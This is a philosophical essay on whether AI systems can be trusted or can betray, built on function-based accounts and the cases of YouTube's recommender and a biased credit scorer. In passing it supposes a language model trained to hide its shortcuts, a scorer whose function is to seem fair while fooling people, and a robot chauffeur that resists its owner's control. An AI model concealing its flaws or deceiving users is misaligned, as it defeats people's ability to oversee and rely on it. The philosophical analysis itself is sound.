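One of Ryan's examples, taken from Potter, is also a problem for the view that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet obligations. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff properly, but only because he fears legal sanctions. If they know this, they may consider him reliable, but they don't consider him trustworthy. Yet if his fear is strong and constant, he has a strong disposition to meet his obligations toward them. Simion and Kelp could reply that the disposition is weak because it would disappear if the law changed. But it seems the women still wouldn't consider him trustworthy if the law were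 certain to stay.

Ryan also discusses a robot chauffeur imagined by the philosopher Tavani. Tavani needs to get his wife to hospital and orders the robot to drive through a red light. The robot refuses and resists when he tries to take control, because its job is to protect the passengers. Tavani feels let down, but admits that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, since the robot's program left it no freedom to do anything else. Simion and Kelp could agree, but for a different reason. If driving safely is the robot's function, it met its obligation by refusing. They would disagree with Tavani if the robot had crashed because of a fault in its program, since it would then have breached a functional norm despite being no freer than before.

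The philosopher Pepijn Al objects that trusting a machine doesn't affect it. Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, builds on work by Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson about what trust is for. Depending on one another makes people vulnerable, and trust reduces that vulnerability. Al explains in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* that trusting a friend signals "I'm counting on you", which gives a trustworthy friend an extra reason to act. But a car is no less likely to break down because its driver trusts it, and blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn won't improve its next route.

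Some things other than people can pass this test. Ryan puts a dog that tears up a couch in the same class as a computer that won't start, since both can only disappoint us. But Al thinks dogs can be trustworthy, because they can respond to the trust people place in them. Hospitals can too, through the people who work there. Al argues that a hospital whose staff didn't care whether patients trusted them wouldn't be trustworthy, even if its care were perfect.

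Chatbots make the test harder to apply, because a user can type that a great deal depends on the answer and the model may then answer more carefully. If training rewarded careful answers to such messages, giving them could be one of the model's selected-effect functions. But the network received only the words, so training would have favoured the same response whether or not the users trusted the system. This history therefore wouldn't show that the model responds to trust as well as to talk of trust. Al's claim is in any case limited to narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks.

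### Kelp and Simion's defence

Kelp and Simion first doubt that their account implies that AI can betray anyone. The argument for this implication is that if an AI system is trustworthy, it is permissible, and therefore possible, to trust it. If trust always involves a risk of betrayal, the system could then betray the person who trusts it. Kelp and Simion deny that trustworthiness always makes trust permissible. A joker could surround a perfectly trustworthy person with false evidence of dishonesty, and nobody who saw this evidence ought to trust that person.

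They are right about the joker, but the argument needs only one trustworthy system whose users have good evidence about it. Trusting that system would be permissible, and the rest of the argument would follow. Simion and Kelp themselves wrote in their 2023 paper that presumably we should trust people and things to do what they are trustworthy to do.

In their more important reply, Kelp and Simion accept that AI systems can betray people. On their reading of Hawley's example, someone who gets used to a colleague's spare sandwiches only predicts that they will be there. Trust goes with a normative expectation, which is an expectation that someone ought to do something because a norm requires it. They argue that functions supply AI systems with norms, so users are entitled to have normative expectations of these systems and can be betrayed when the systems fall short.

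But if having a function were enough to create an obligation that a machine could betray, a light bulb that failed early would betray the person reading under it. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical debate, find it out of place to accuse a car of betrayal or demand an apology from it when the engine won't start. Deriving obligations from functions seems to confuse expecting *that* something will be as it should with expecting something *of* someone. A person can think that a crooked picture ought to hang straight without expecting anything of the picture.

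Kelp and Simion also appeal to how people talk. Someone might say that they trust their own car because it is nearly new, well maintained and from a trustworthy brand, but distrust the neighbour's, which is old and hasn't passed a safety test in years. If machines can't be objects of trust, people who say this are mistaken about their own attitudes, and the critics must explain why. Durán and Pozzi answer that this use of "trust" is figurative, and that people rely on cars rather than trust them.

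Both sides seem to claim too much here. The driver who trusts the new car needn't be mistaken or speaking figuratively, because "trust" has an ordinary predictive sense, which Faulkner also recognises. But drivers don't usually expect apologies from their cars, so how they talk is evidence that people trust machines in this predictive sense, not that machines can betray them. *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI* takes a similar position. It traces the objection that trust requires human features to two assumptions, one about how trustworthy AI is related to trust between people and the other about whether talk of trust in AI is literal, and argues that giving up either is enough to make sense of trust in AI.

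Kelp and Simion have a better argument for those who doubt that machines can betray anyone. They cite the official motto of the United States, "In God We Trust". Believers who think God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good trust God but see no risk that God will betray them. If that is right, trust doesn't require a risk of betrayal, and people could trust machines that can't betray them. But believers also think God makes promises and cares about people, which could distinguish trust in God from reliance. A GPS has only its functional norms, so the example leaves open whether those norms are enough to distinguish trusting a GPS from relying on it.

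Kelp and Simion object to Song's alternative, arguing that betrayal by a network is no more or less plausible than betrayal by an AI system. This seems too quick, because a network that includes a hospital includes people who can hear a complaint, apologise and change how they work. Their stronger objection is that a network can be unjust even when everyone in it means well. Song's 2024 version requires well-established social systems, perhaps to deal with such cases. But a system of racial discrimination can be well established, so the requirement helps only if the systems must also be just.

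### Whom does a machine owe?

Choi shows more exactly where the betrayal argument goes wrong by distinguishing duties that people owe to particular others from duties that they may owe to no one in particular. If one person fails in a duty to another for no reason, the other may rightly feel betrayed. As an example of the second kind, Choi suggests that the rich are obliged to give to the poor even if the poor have no right to their money. A rich person who gives nothing then does wrong, but the poor wouldn't be entitled to feel betrayed. So the absence of betrayal in a case like Ann's doesn't prove that there was no obligation.

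If a tumour detector had an obligation to find tumours, it might owe this to the patient, the doctor, the hospital that bought it, or the company that keeps selling it. The detector's selection history doesn't determine which. It may show who benefited from earlier detectors, but someone can benefit from a thing without having a claim on it, as passers-by benefit from a neighbour's garden.

An organ can violate the norm set by its function without breaking an obligation to anyone. Some tapeworms have hooks on their heads whose function is to grip the host's gut. If the hooks slip, they fail at that function, and the host is better off. It would be strange to say that the hooks have wronged the host, and almost as strange to say that they have wronged the tapeworm.

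If functional norms are obligations at all, then, they are probably owed to no one. Simion and Kelp could accept this, and it would let them answer Song more simply than they do. A GPS that sends a driver into a river would breach an obligation, but not one it owed to the driver, so the driver couldn't rightly feel betrayed by it. But Simion and Kelp then couldn't use functional norms to show that machines can betray people, or use betrayal to explain why trusting a GPS is more than relying on it.

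Someone may still have betrayed the driver. Durán and Pozzi describe the philosopher Philip Nickel's view, which separates the system that ought to work from the people who have a duty to make it work. A doctor who lets an AI system estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery gives the system some of the authority to decide, and expects it to work as it should, given its function. The obligation to make sure that it works belongs to its developers rather than to the system, and the doctor trusts them through the system.

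Nickel's view gives functional norms a modest but useful role. A function helps determine what the GPS should do, and the manufacturer owes the driver a GPS that does it. The crooked picture has the same division, since the standard applies to the picture and the duty belongs to a person. The view also gives the right result for the navigator, because her skill can function well or badly but nobody is entitled to make her use it.

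Durán and Pozzi object that Nickel leaves unclear whom or what the doctor trusts, since it ultimately seems to be the developers. Margit Sutrop says explicitly that trust in AI is trust in the people and institutions behind it. Durán and Pozzi think systems that learn and adapt pose a problem for both views, because developers may be unable to foresee what such a system will do. But a person can have a duty to prevent a kind of failure without foreseeing each instance. A carmaker owes its customers working brakes even if it couldn't have predicted which part would break. Ryan similarly argues that companies shouldn't escape responsibility just because their systems act in ways they didn't design.

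Others try to keep the machine itself as the object of trust. Georg Starke and colleagues credit AI systems with a minimal kind of agency, like that of a key designed so that nobody can take it out of the lock without locking the door. Chen (2021) also allows AI systems a kind of intentionality, derived from their makers, and wants engineers to aim for systems that are disposed to prove reliable when others trust them. Ferrario and colleagues require neither agency nor norms. On their account, a doctor who has checked a system's record begins to trust it once the doctor no longer feels any need to monitor it. Durán and Pozzi doubt that a key's sort of agency is enough for responsibility and ask why someone who stops checking is doing more than relying on the system, but they leave the dispute unresolved.

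Like Starke and colleagues, Simion and Kelp make the machine itself answerable to a norm, but like Ferrario and colleagues, they don't require it to be an agent. This is coherent as long as the norm is only a standard of correct working. It is doubtful if the norm has to be an obligation, and more doubtful still if breaking it has to count as betrayal.

If the obligation lies with people, it also doesn't extend to every function that training produces. A developer may owe users a tumour detector that finds tumours. But if training has given a language model the function of keeping quiet about its shortcuts, its developer has no duty to make sure that it does so, and probably has a duty to stop it.

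## Can a system do what it was selected for and still not deserve trust?

A language model that training has selected not to disclose its shortcuts might perform that function every time, but this would give nobody a reason to trust it. Simion and Kelp therefore have to decide whether such functions count toward trustworthiness.

Carter presents the choice as a dilemma. If every function counts, a video recommender that persists because it keeps people watching meets its obligations as long as people keep watching, even if it holds their attention with conspiracy theories. Carter thinks YouTube's recommender is such a system, and that an account on which it is maximally trustworthy must be wrong.

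Suppose instead that only representational functions count toward trustworthiness. A system performs a representational function by getting something right, as a cancer detector does when it identifies a tumour. It performs a practical function by bringing something about. Carter holds that many of the most promising AI systems have practical functions, either instead of representational ones or as well as them. One example is AlphaCode, Google DeepMind's system for writing computer programs. If practical functions don't count, AlphaCode can't be trustworthy and is classed with YouTube's recommender, even though it hasn't done anything comparably bad.

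Kelp and Simion agree that AlphaCode shouldn't be excluded in this way. They let practical functions count, so they have to address the recommender.

### What AlphaCode and YouTube's recommender learned from

According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), AlphaCode's developers first trained it with the usual language-modelling objectives on code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, then fine-tuned it on data from programming competitions. Its weights therefore changed mainly according to how well it predicted code that people had written. Carter's claim that the training measured how useful AlphaCode's programs were is not quite right, and better fits later coding models that are rewarded when their programs pass tests. Usefulness does explain why people valued AlphaCode, so writing working programs could still be a function of the product.

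YouTube's recommender has also learned from more than viewing time. By YouTube's account, the company relied on clicks until 2012, when adding viewing time immediately cut views by 20%. It later began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gave the video four or five. Most viewers don't answer, so YouTube trained a model to predict their ratings and checks its predictions against real answers held back from training. A YouTube help page now lists the recommender's goals as helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximising their long-term satisfaction.

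The model that predicts ratings has a representational function, since it succeeds by being right about viewers. So restricting the account to representational functions would still cover part of YouTube's recommender. That model could be highly trustworthy to predict ratings, and the recommender could use its predictions to choose what to show.

High ratings don't rule out conspiracy theories either. YouTube points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so it uses separate classifiers, trained on human evaluators' judgments, to rank such "borderline" videos lower. The company reports that after it began doing this in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching borderline videos that it had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

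### Do recommenders work against their users?

Carter's claim that YouTube promotes conspiracy theories rests partly on *Technologically scaffolded atypical cognition*, a 2020 paper that Carter co-wrote. The paper argues that YouTube favours videos people will watch to the end, because people who finish one video are likely to watch the next and see more advertisements.

Later evidence gives a milder picture for most viewers. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, found that the recommender led people into ever narrower ranges of content but not into increasingly extreme content. According to *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026), a blog post about the audit, the researchers recruited 1,639 people, who used their own YouTube accounts. Half chose videos freely, and the other half followed a rule such as always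 clicking the second recommendation. Among those following a rule, the ideological differences between what liberals and conservatives saw largely disappeared, which suggests that people's own choices had produced most of those differences. But the data come from late 2020, so they cannot show what the recommender did before the 2019 changes.

The results are less reassuring for people already interested in conspiracy theories. *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms* (2023) reports that users who started with conspiracy videos quickly received a much larger share of them, and that the effect was much harder to reverse than to cause.

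What people read on other sites may also affect what YouTube recommends. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) used automated browsers to imitate people who read misinformation on news sites and then returned to YouTube. When the browser let Google track these visits, the recommended videos became slightly more similar in wording and topic to known false claims, by 0.0134 on a scale with a maximum of 1. There was no increase in a browser that blocked tracking. The results are preliminary, and the measure doesn't distinguish a video that repeats a false claim from one that refutes it.

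Twitter's ranking is a clearer case of a recommender working against its users. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a list of the newest posts. The ranking amplified angry posts that attacked the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also didn't prefer the political posts that the ranking chose. If Twitter kept the ranking because it increased engagement, the ranking was doing what it was selected to do while serving users badly.

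Carter's objection therefore holds if even one system performs its functions well while harming the people who are supposed to trust it, whether or not YouTube still fits the description.

### The recommender and the credit scorer

The philosopher Rune Nyrup develops the same objection and explains why it arises. Simion and Kelp's account works well for knives because knives persist by serving their users, who are also the people who need to trust them. Recommenders, however, persist by serving platforms, which gain if viewers can't stop watching or keep scrolling through upsetting news, whether or not the viewers benefit.

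Nyrup's other case is a credit scorer that predicts which applicants will fail to repay a loan. Lenders want as few wrong predictions as possible, and the most efficient way to achieve this can be to learn the majority's patterns very closely and treat a small group with different patterns as noise. Nyrup stresses that this can happen even if the training data are accurate and representative.

A hypothetical example shows how a system can do what it was selected for and still not deserve trust. A lender has 10,000 applicants, 90% of whom belong to the majority group. One model scores 95% of the majority correctly but only 70% of the minority, while another scores 91% of both groups correctly. Selecting for overall accuracy would favor the first model, which is correct for 92.5% of all applicants, even though it is much less accurate for the minority.

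| Scorer | Wrong about 9,000 majority applicants | Wrong about 1,000 minority applicants | Wrong in total | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 450 | 300 | 750 | 92.5% |
| Even | 810 | 90 | 900 | 91% |

A lender that cares only about overall accuracy will choose the uneven scorer, though it makes more than three times as many mistakes about the minority. The lender would make the same choice as long as that scorer was right about more than 55% of minority applicants, because 95% accuracy for the majority contributes 85.5 percentage points to overall accuracy. An extra point of accuracy for the majority raises overall accuracy nine times as much as an extra point for the minority.

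If lenders keep choosing in this way, credit scorers are selected for overall accuracy, and the uneven scorer has more of it. Predicting who will repay is also a representational function if anything is. So Carter's restricted version of the account still includes this function, even though it excludes most of the recommender's.

### Could fairness be one of the functions?

Simion and Kelp might say that a good credit scorer also has the function of treating groups fairly, and that a good recommender also has the function of not polarising people. A scorer that treats groups unevenly would then fall short of an obligation. Nyrup considers two ways to add such functions and rejects both.

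A system might have fairness as a function because its designers intended it to be fair, but a system whose designers didn't care about fairness would have no such function. Good intentions could even count against a system. Nyrup imagines two recommenders. The first was designed to increase engagement and avoid polarisation, but it reduces polarisation only slightly. The second was designed only to increase engagement, and it does so perfectly. On this account, the second seems more trustworthy, because the first partly fails at one of its functions.

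Simion and Kelp can avoid this ranking by comparing the two systems on the same task. The first has an obligation to avoid polarisation and a weak disposition to meet it, so it is slightly trustworthy to avoid polarisation. The second has no such obligation and isn't trustworthy to avoid polarisation at all. They would get the wrong ranking only if they judged each system by the share of its own obligations that it meets. Nyrup's simpler point about designers who never cared still remains.

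The second way is to say that fairness has been selected for, because people prefer fair systems and so fair systems persist. In 2023 Nyrup thought it an open question whether concern about bias and polarisation had done much to slow the spread of AI. There is now more evidence of such pressure on recommenders. YouTube says that advertisers avoid borderline videos and that "responsibility is good for business". *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (Duffy 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California jury found that the two companies had designed their platforms negligently and harmed a young woman. She named recommendation algorithms and automatic playback among the causes, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). Google plans to appeal.

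Regulators are also pressing platforms to protect children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested YouTube with accounts simulating 13-year-old girls. The share of recommendations that promoted harmful eating-disorder content fell from one in three in 2024 to one in nine in 2026, according to MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026). The group links the fall to new British and European laws. Those laws don't cover American accounts, but MyJoyOnline reports similar results for them, so either YouTube changed its system everywhere or something else contributed.

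If harmful recommenders cost platforms money and safer ones replace them, then avoiding harm may become a selected-effect function of recommenders. But they would gain that function only through this selection. An identical recommender from before the lawsuits and laws that created the pressure would have had no obligation to protect children, so showing them the same videos would not have violated one.

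Nyrup also objects that this way of adding fairness is circular. A theory of trustworthiness should explain which systems are good candidates for trust. But if a system is trustworthy because it has the features that made people trust and use systems like it, the explanation depends on which systems people already trust.

The charge of circularity seems too strong. Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness by functions, and functions by what past systems did, so the definition doesn't mention trust. If people tested credit scorers for bias and dropped the biased ones, the remaining scorers survived because they were fair, and the theory could account for this without circularity. The problem arises when people can't tell whether a system is biased. Nyrup asks about a type of system that persists because it convinces users that it is unbiased, whether or not it is. Its function would be to seem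 fair, so it would meet its obligations by fooling people.

The credit scorer raises a further problem because lenders choose it and rejected applicants usually have no say. Better information wouldn't solve this, since applicants could know exactly how biased the scorer was and still have no effect on whether it stayed in use.

### The trustworthy gang member

Kelp and Simion reply that trustworthiness is always, in the first place, trustworthiness to do a particular task. If YouTube's recommender has a maximally strong disposition to keep people watching, it is maximally trustworthy to keep people watching, and they think this is the right result. It isn't trustworthy to prevent conspiracy theories or to do what is morally right, because it has no function, and so no obligation, to do either.

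Kelp and Simion add that this also holds for trustworthiness within a role. A gang member who promptly carries out a killing for his boss is to that extent a trustworthy gang member. Killing is far worse than spreading conspiracy theories, but it doesn't make him any less trustworthy in that role. They think the same goes for AI.

A gang member can be trustworthy, but the person who calls him that is presumably his boss, or someone looking at him from the boss's point of view. His victims would also be right to say he can't be trusted. Similarly, the company that owns a recommender system can trust it to keep people watching, while a viewer may want to know whether its recommendations are any good.

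Simion and Kelp can include the viewer, because on their 2023 account the speakers' interests help determine which tasks count. When a viewer asks whether the recommender is trustworthy, the relevant task may be recommending videos that don't mislead. The recommender then isn't trustworthy, which is the answer Carter wanted, but the reason is that it has no obligation to avoid misleading people. That explanation is less satisfying because it applies equally to a toaster. Carter's complaint was that the recommender is a paradigm of *untrustworthiness*, which a toaster isn't.

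The reply works better for the credit scorer. We can treat scoring minority applicants as a separate task, which the uneven scorer is less disposed to do well. A minority applicant could then truthfully call it less trustworthy than the even scorer, but only if the scorer has an obligation to be right about minority applicants in particular. It has that obligation if its function is to predict whether each applicant will repay, but not if its function is to keep the total number of mistakes low. Lenders' choices fit the second description at least as well as the first.

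### Do safety and justice still belong on the lists?

Simion and Kelp wrote in 2023 that safety and justice belong on lists for trustworthy AI because systems should be safe and just "insofar as" this amounts to working properly. In their 2024 reply, they say that moral norms govern how people should use and modify a recommender but don't affect how trustworthy it is.

The two statements are consistent, but together they make the explanation much narrower than it first appeared. Justice belongs on the list for credit scorers only if lenders intended it or unjust scorers have done worse, and in the numerical example the unjust scorer does better. So the account explains safety and justice where designers already cared about them or the market already rewarded them. It takes them off the list where nobody with influence cared about them, which is where people most wanted a list.

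Simion and Kelp could accept this and say that the lists are wrong. They could add that an unjust credit scorer is objectionable for reasons unrelated to trust. This position is consistent, but it means that a government asking for "trustworthy AI" may be asking for something unjust, and needs separate requirements to rule that out.

Elsewhere in the same reply, Kelp and Simion give moral considerations more weight. They object to Song, for example, that people shouldn't trust an unjust network. If a network's injustice is a reason not to trust it, it is unclear why the injustice of a credit scorer within the network is irrelevant to whether the scorer is trustworthy.

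They might answer that whether something is trustworthy and whether one should trust it are different questions, as in their example of the honest person surrounded by false evidence. But Song could say the same about the unjust network, and their objection to Song would then fail.

### Norms for a role

Nyrup keeps the idea that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet obligations, but instead derives those obligations from the norms that *should* govern the system's role in a social practice, given how the system's presence changes that practice. This view, which Nyrup calls "modest anthropocentrism", gives AI systems obligations like those of people in similar roles, but doesn't require the systems to be conscious or morally responsible.

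A social practice, a notion Nyrup takes from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, is a pattern of learned behaviour in which shared meanings let people coordinate and hold one another to account. For example, "The biopsy came back positive" is a diagnosis only if the right sort of person says it in the right setting. The speaker must then have evidence for it, and the patient becomes entitled to certain kinds of care. An AI system takes part in a practice if it performs such an act itself or contributes to the acts people perform. A program that diagnoses patients automatically and one that only advises a doctor therefore both take part in medical diagnosis.

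We can find a system's obligations by asking what purpose the practice it is used in serves, and which norms would best serve that purpose with the system in place. Diagnosis, for example, helps direct medical resources and excuses sick people from ordinary duties such as work. In modern Western medicine, it also supports patients' control over their own lives. Patients need to understand what is wrong with them to consent to treatment and plan for the future, so somebody has to explain it to them.

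Suppose two hospitals use the same tumour detector, which can't explain its results. At one, doctors still examine each case closely and can explain the diagnosis. The practice works, and the detector has no obligation to explain anything. At the other, doctors rely on the detector so heavily that they no longer understand their patients' conditions. Nobody there can explain the diagnosis, so on Nyrup's view the detector ought to.

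Simion and Kelp would treat the two hospitals alike, because the detectors have the same design and the same history. Nyrup's result is more useful to someone deciding whether to install the detector. Under Nyrup's formula, a machine can acquire an obligation because doctors have let their skills lapse. The formula also allows for the view that the doctors should recover those skills. If the practice would work best with doctors who keep up their understanding, then the norms that should govern it place the duty on them.

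The proposal also suggests what is wrong with the other systems. YouTube compares its recommender to librarians who help people find their way around an enormous library. A librarian who recommended whatever kept readers in the building longest would be doing the job badly. Similarly, if lending should give people a fair chance of credit based on whether they will repay, a scorer that is wrong about three in ten minority applicants fails in its role even if it makes the lender the most money.

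### Objections to the alternative

Kelp and Simion doubt that appealing to social function helps with YouTube. They suggest that the recommender's social function is to recommend watchable content, which it could do perfectly while promoting conspiracy theories. This is a fair objection to Nyrup's first approximation, that the right norms are those that best serve the practice's overall function. The function could be described differently, since many people use YouTube for news, but Nyrup gives no method for choosing among descriptions.

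Nyrup recognises a version of the problem, which is that many existing practices partly serve unjust ends, and a system that helped them do so wouldn't deserve to be called trustworthy. One solution Nyrup mentions is to define social practices as patterns of behaviour that benefit everyone who takes part, or that let people hold one another to account. Kelp and Simion answer that YouTube's recommendations might then not belong to a social practice. The recommender would have no role and no obligations, so the account wouldn't apply to it.

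A small change would meet this objection. Benefiting everyone could be a standard for judging practices rather than part of what makes something a practice. Recommending videos would still be a social practice if it exploited viewers, but a bad one, and the norms that *should* govern it would be those of a better version. This is also the more natural reading of Nyrup's formula. But it means nobody can say whether a recommender is trustworthy without first deciding how recommending ought to work, which is partly a moral question. Nyrup accepts that the finished account would need more substantive moral commitments and leaves them open. The main advantage of Simion and Kelp's account is that it needs only facts about designers and history.

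Kelp and Simion's other objection is that moral norms would apply to too many things. If AI systems are subject to moral norms because they take part in social practices, then so are many other artefacts, and even natural things. Limiting the norms to artefacts with human-like roles doesn't help, because factory machines now do work that people used to do, and Kelp and Simion find it implausible that those machines are subject to moral norms.

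The idea that AI systems are subject to moral norms is implausible if it means that they are open to moral blame, but Nyrup doesn't claim that they are. It sounds much less strange to say that a welding robot should work without injuring anyone nearby, just as the welder it replaced should have. The people who build and run the robot have the duty to make sure that it does. On this reading, Nyrup's norms describe what a system should be like, and they can apply to welding robots even if the robots aren't moral agents. But then the word "obligation" raises the same difficulty for Nyrup as it does for Simion and Kelp, since a standard for a machine isn't yet a duty that the machine has.

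Kelp and Simion grant that if a recommender promotes conspiracy theories, that is a reason to use it cautiously, change it or perhaps not use it at all. They deny only that this makes it less trustworthy. But a viewer who asks whether to trust a recommender usually wants to know whether to act on its recommendations. On Kelp and Simion's account, the viewer could learn that the recommender is maximally trustworthy to keep people watching and still not know whether to act on what it recommends.
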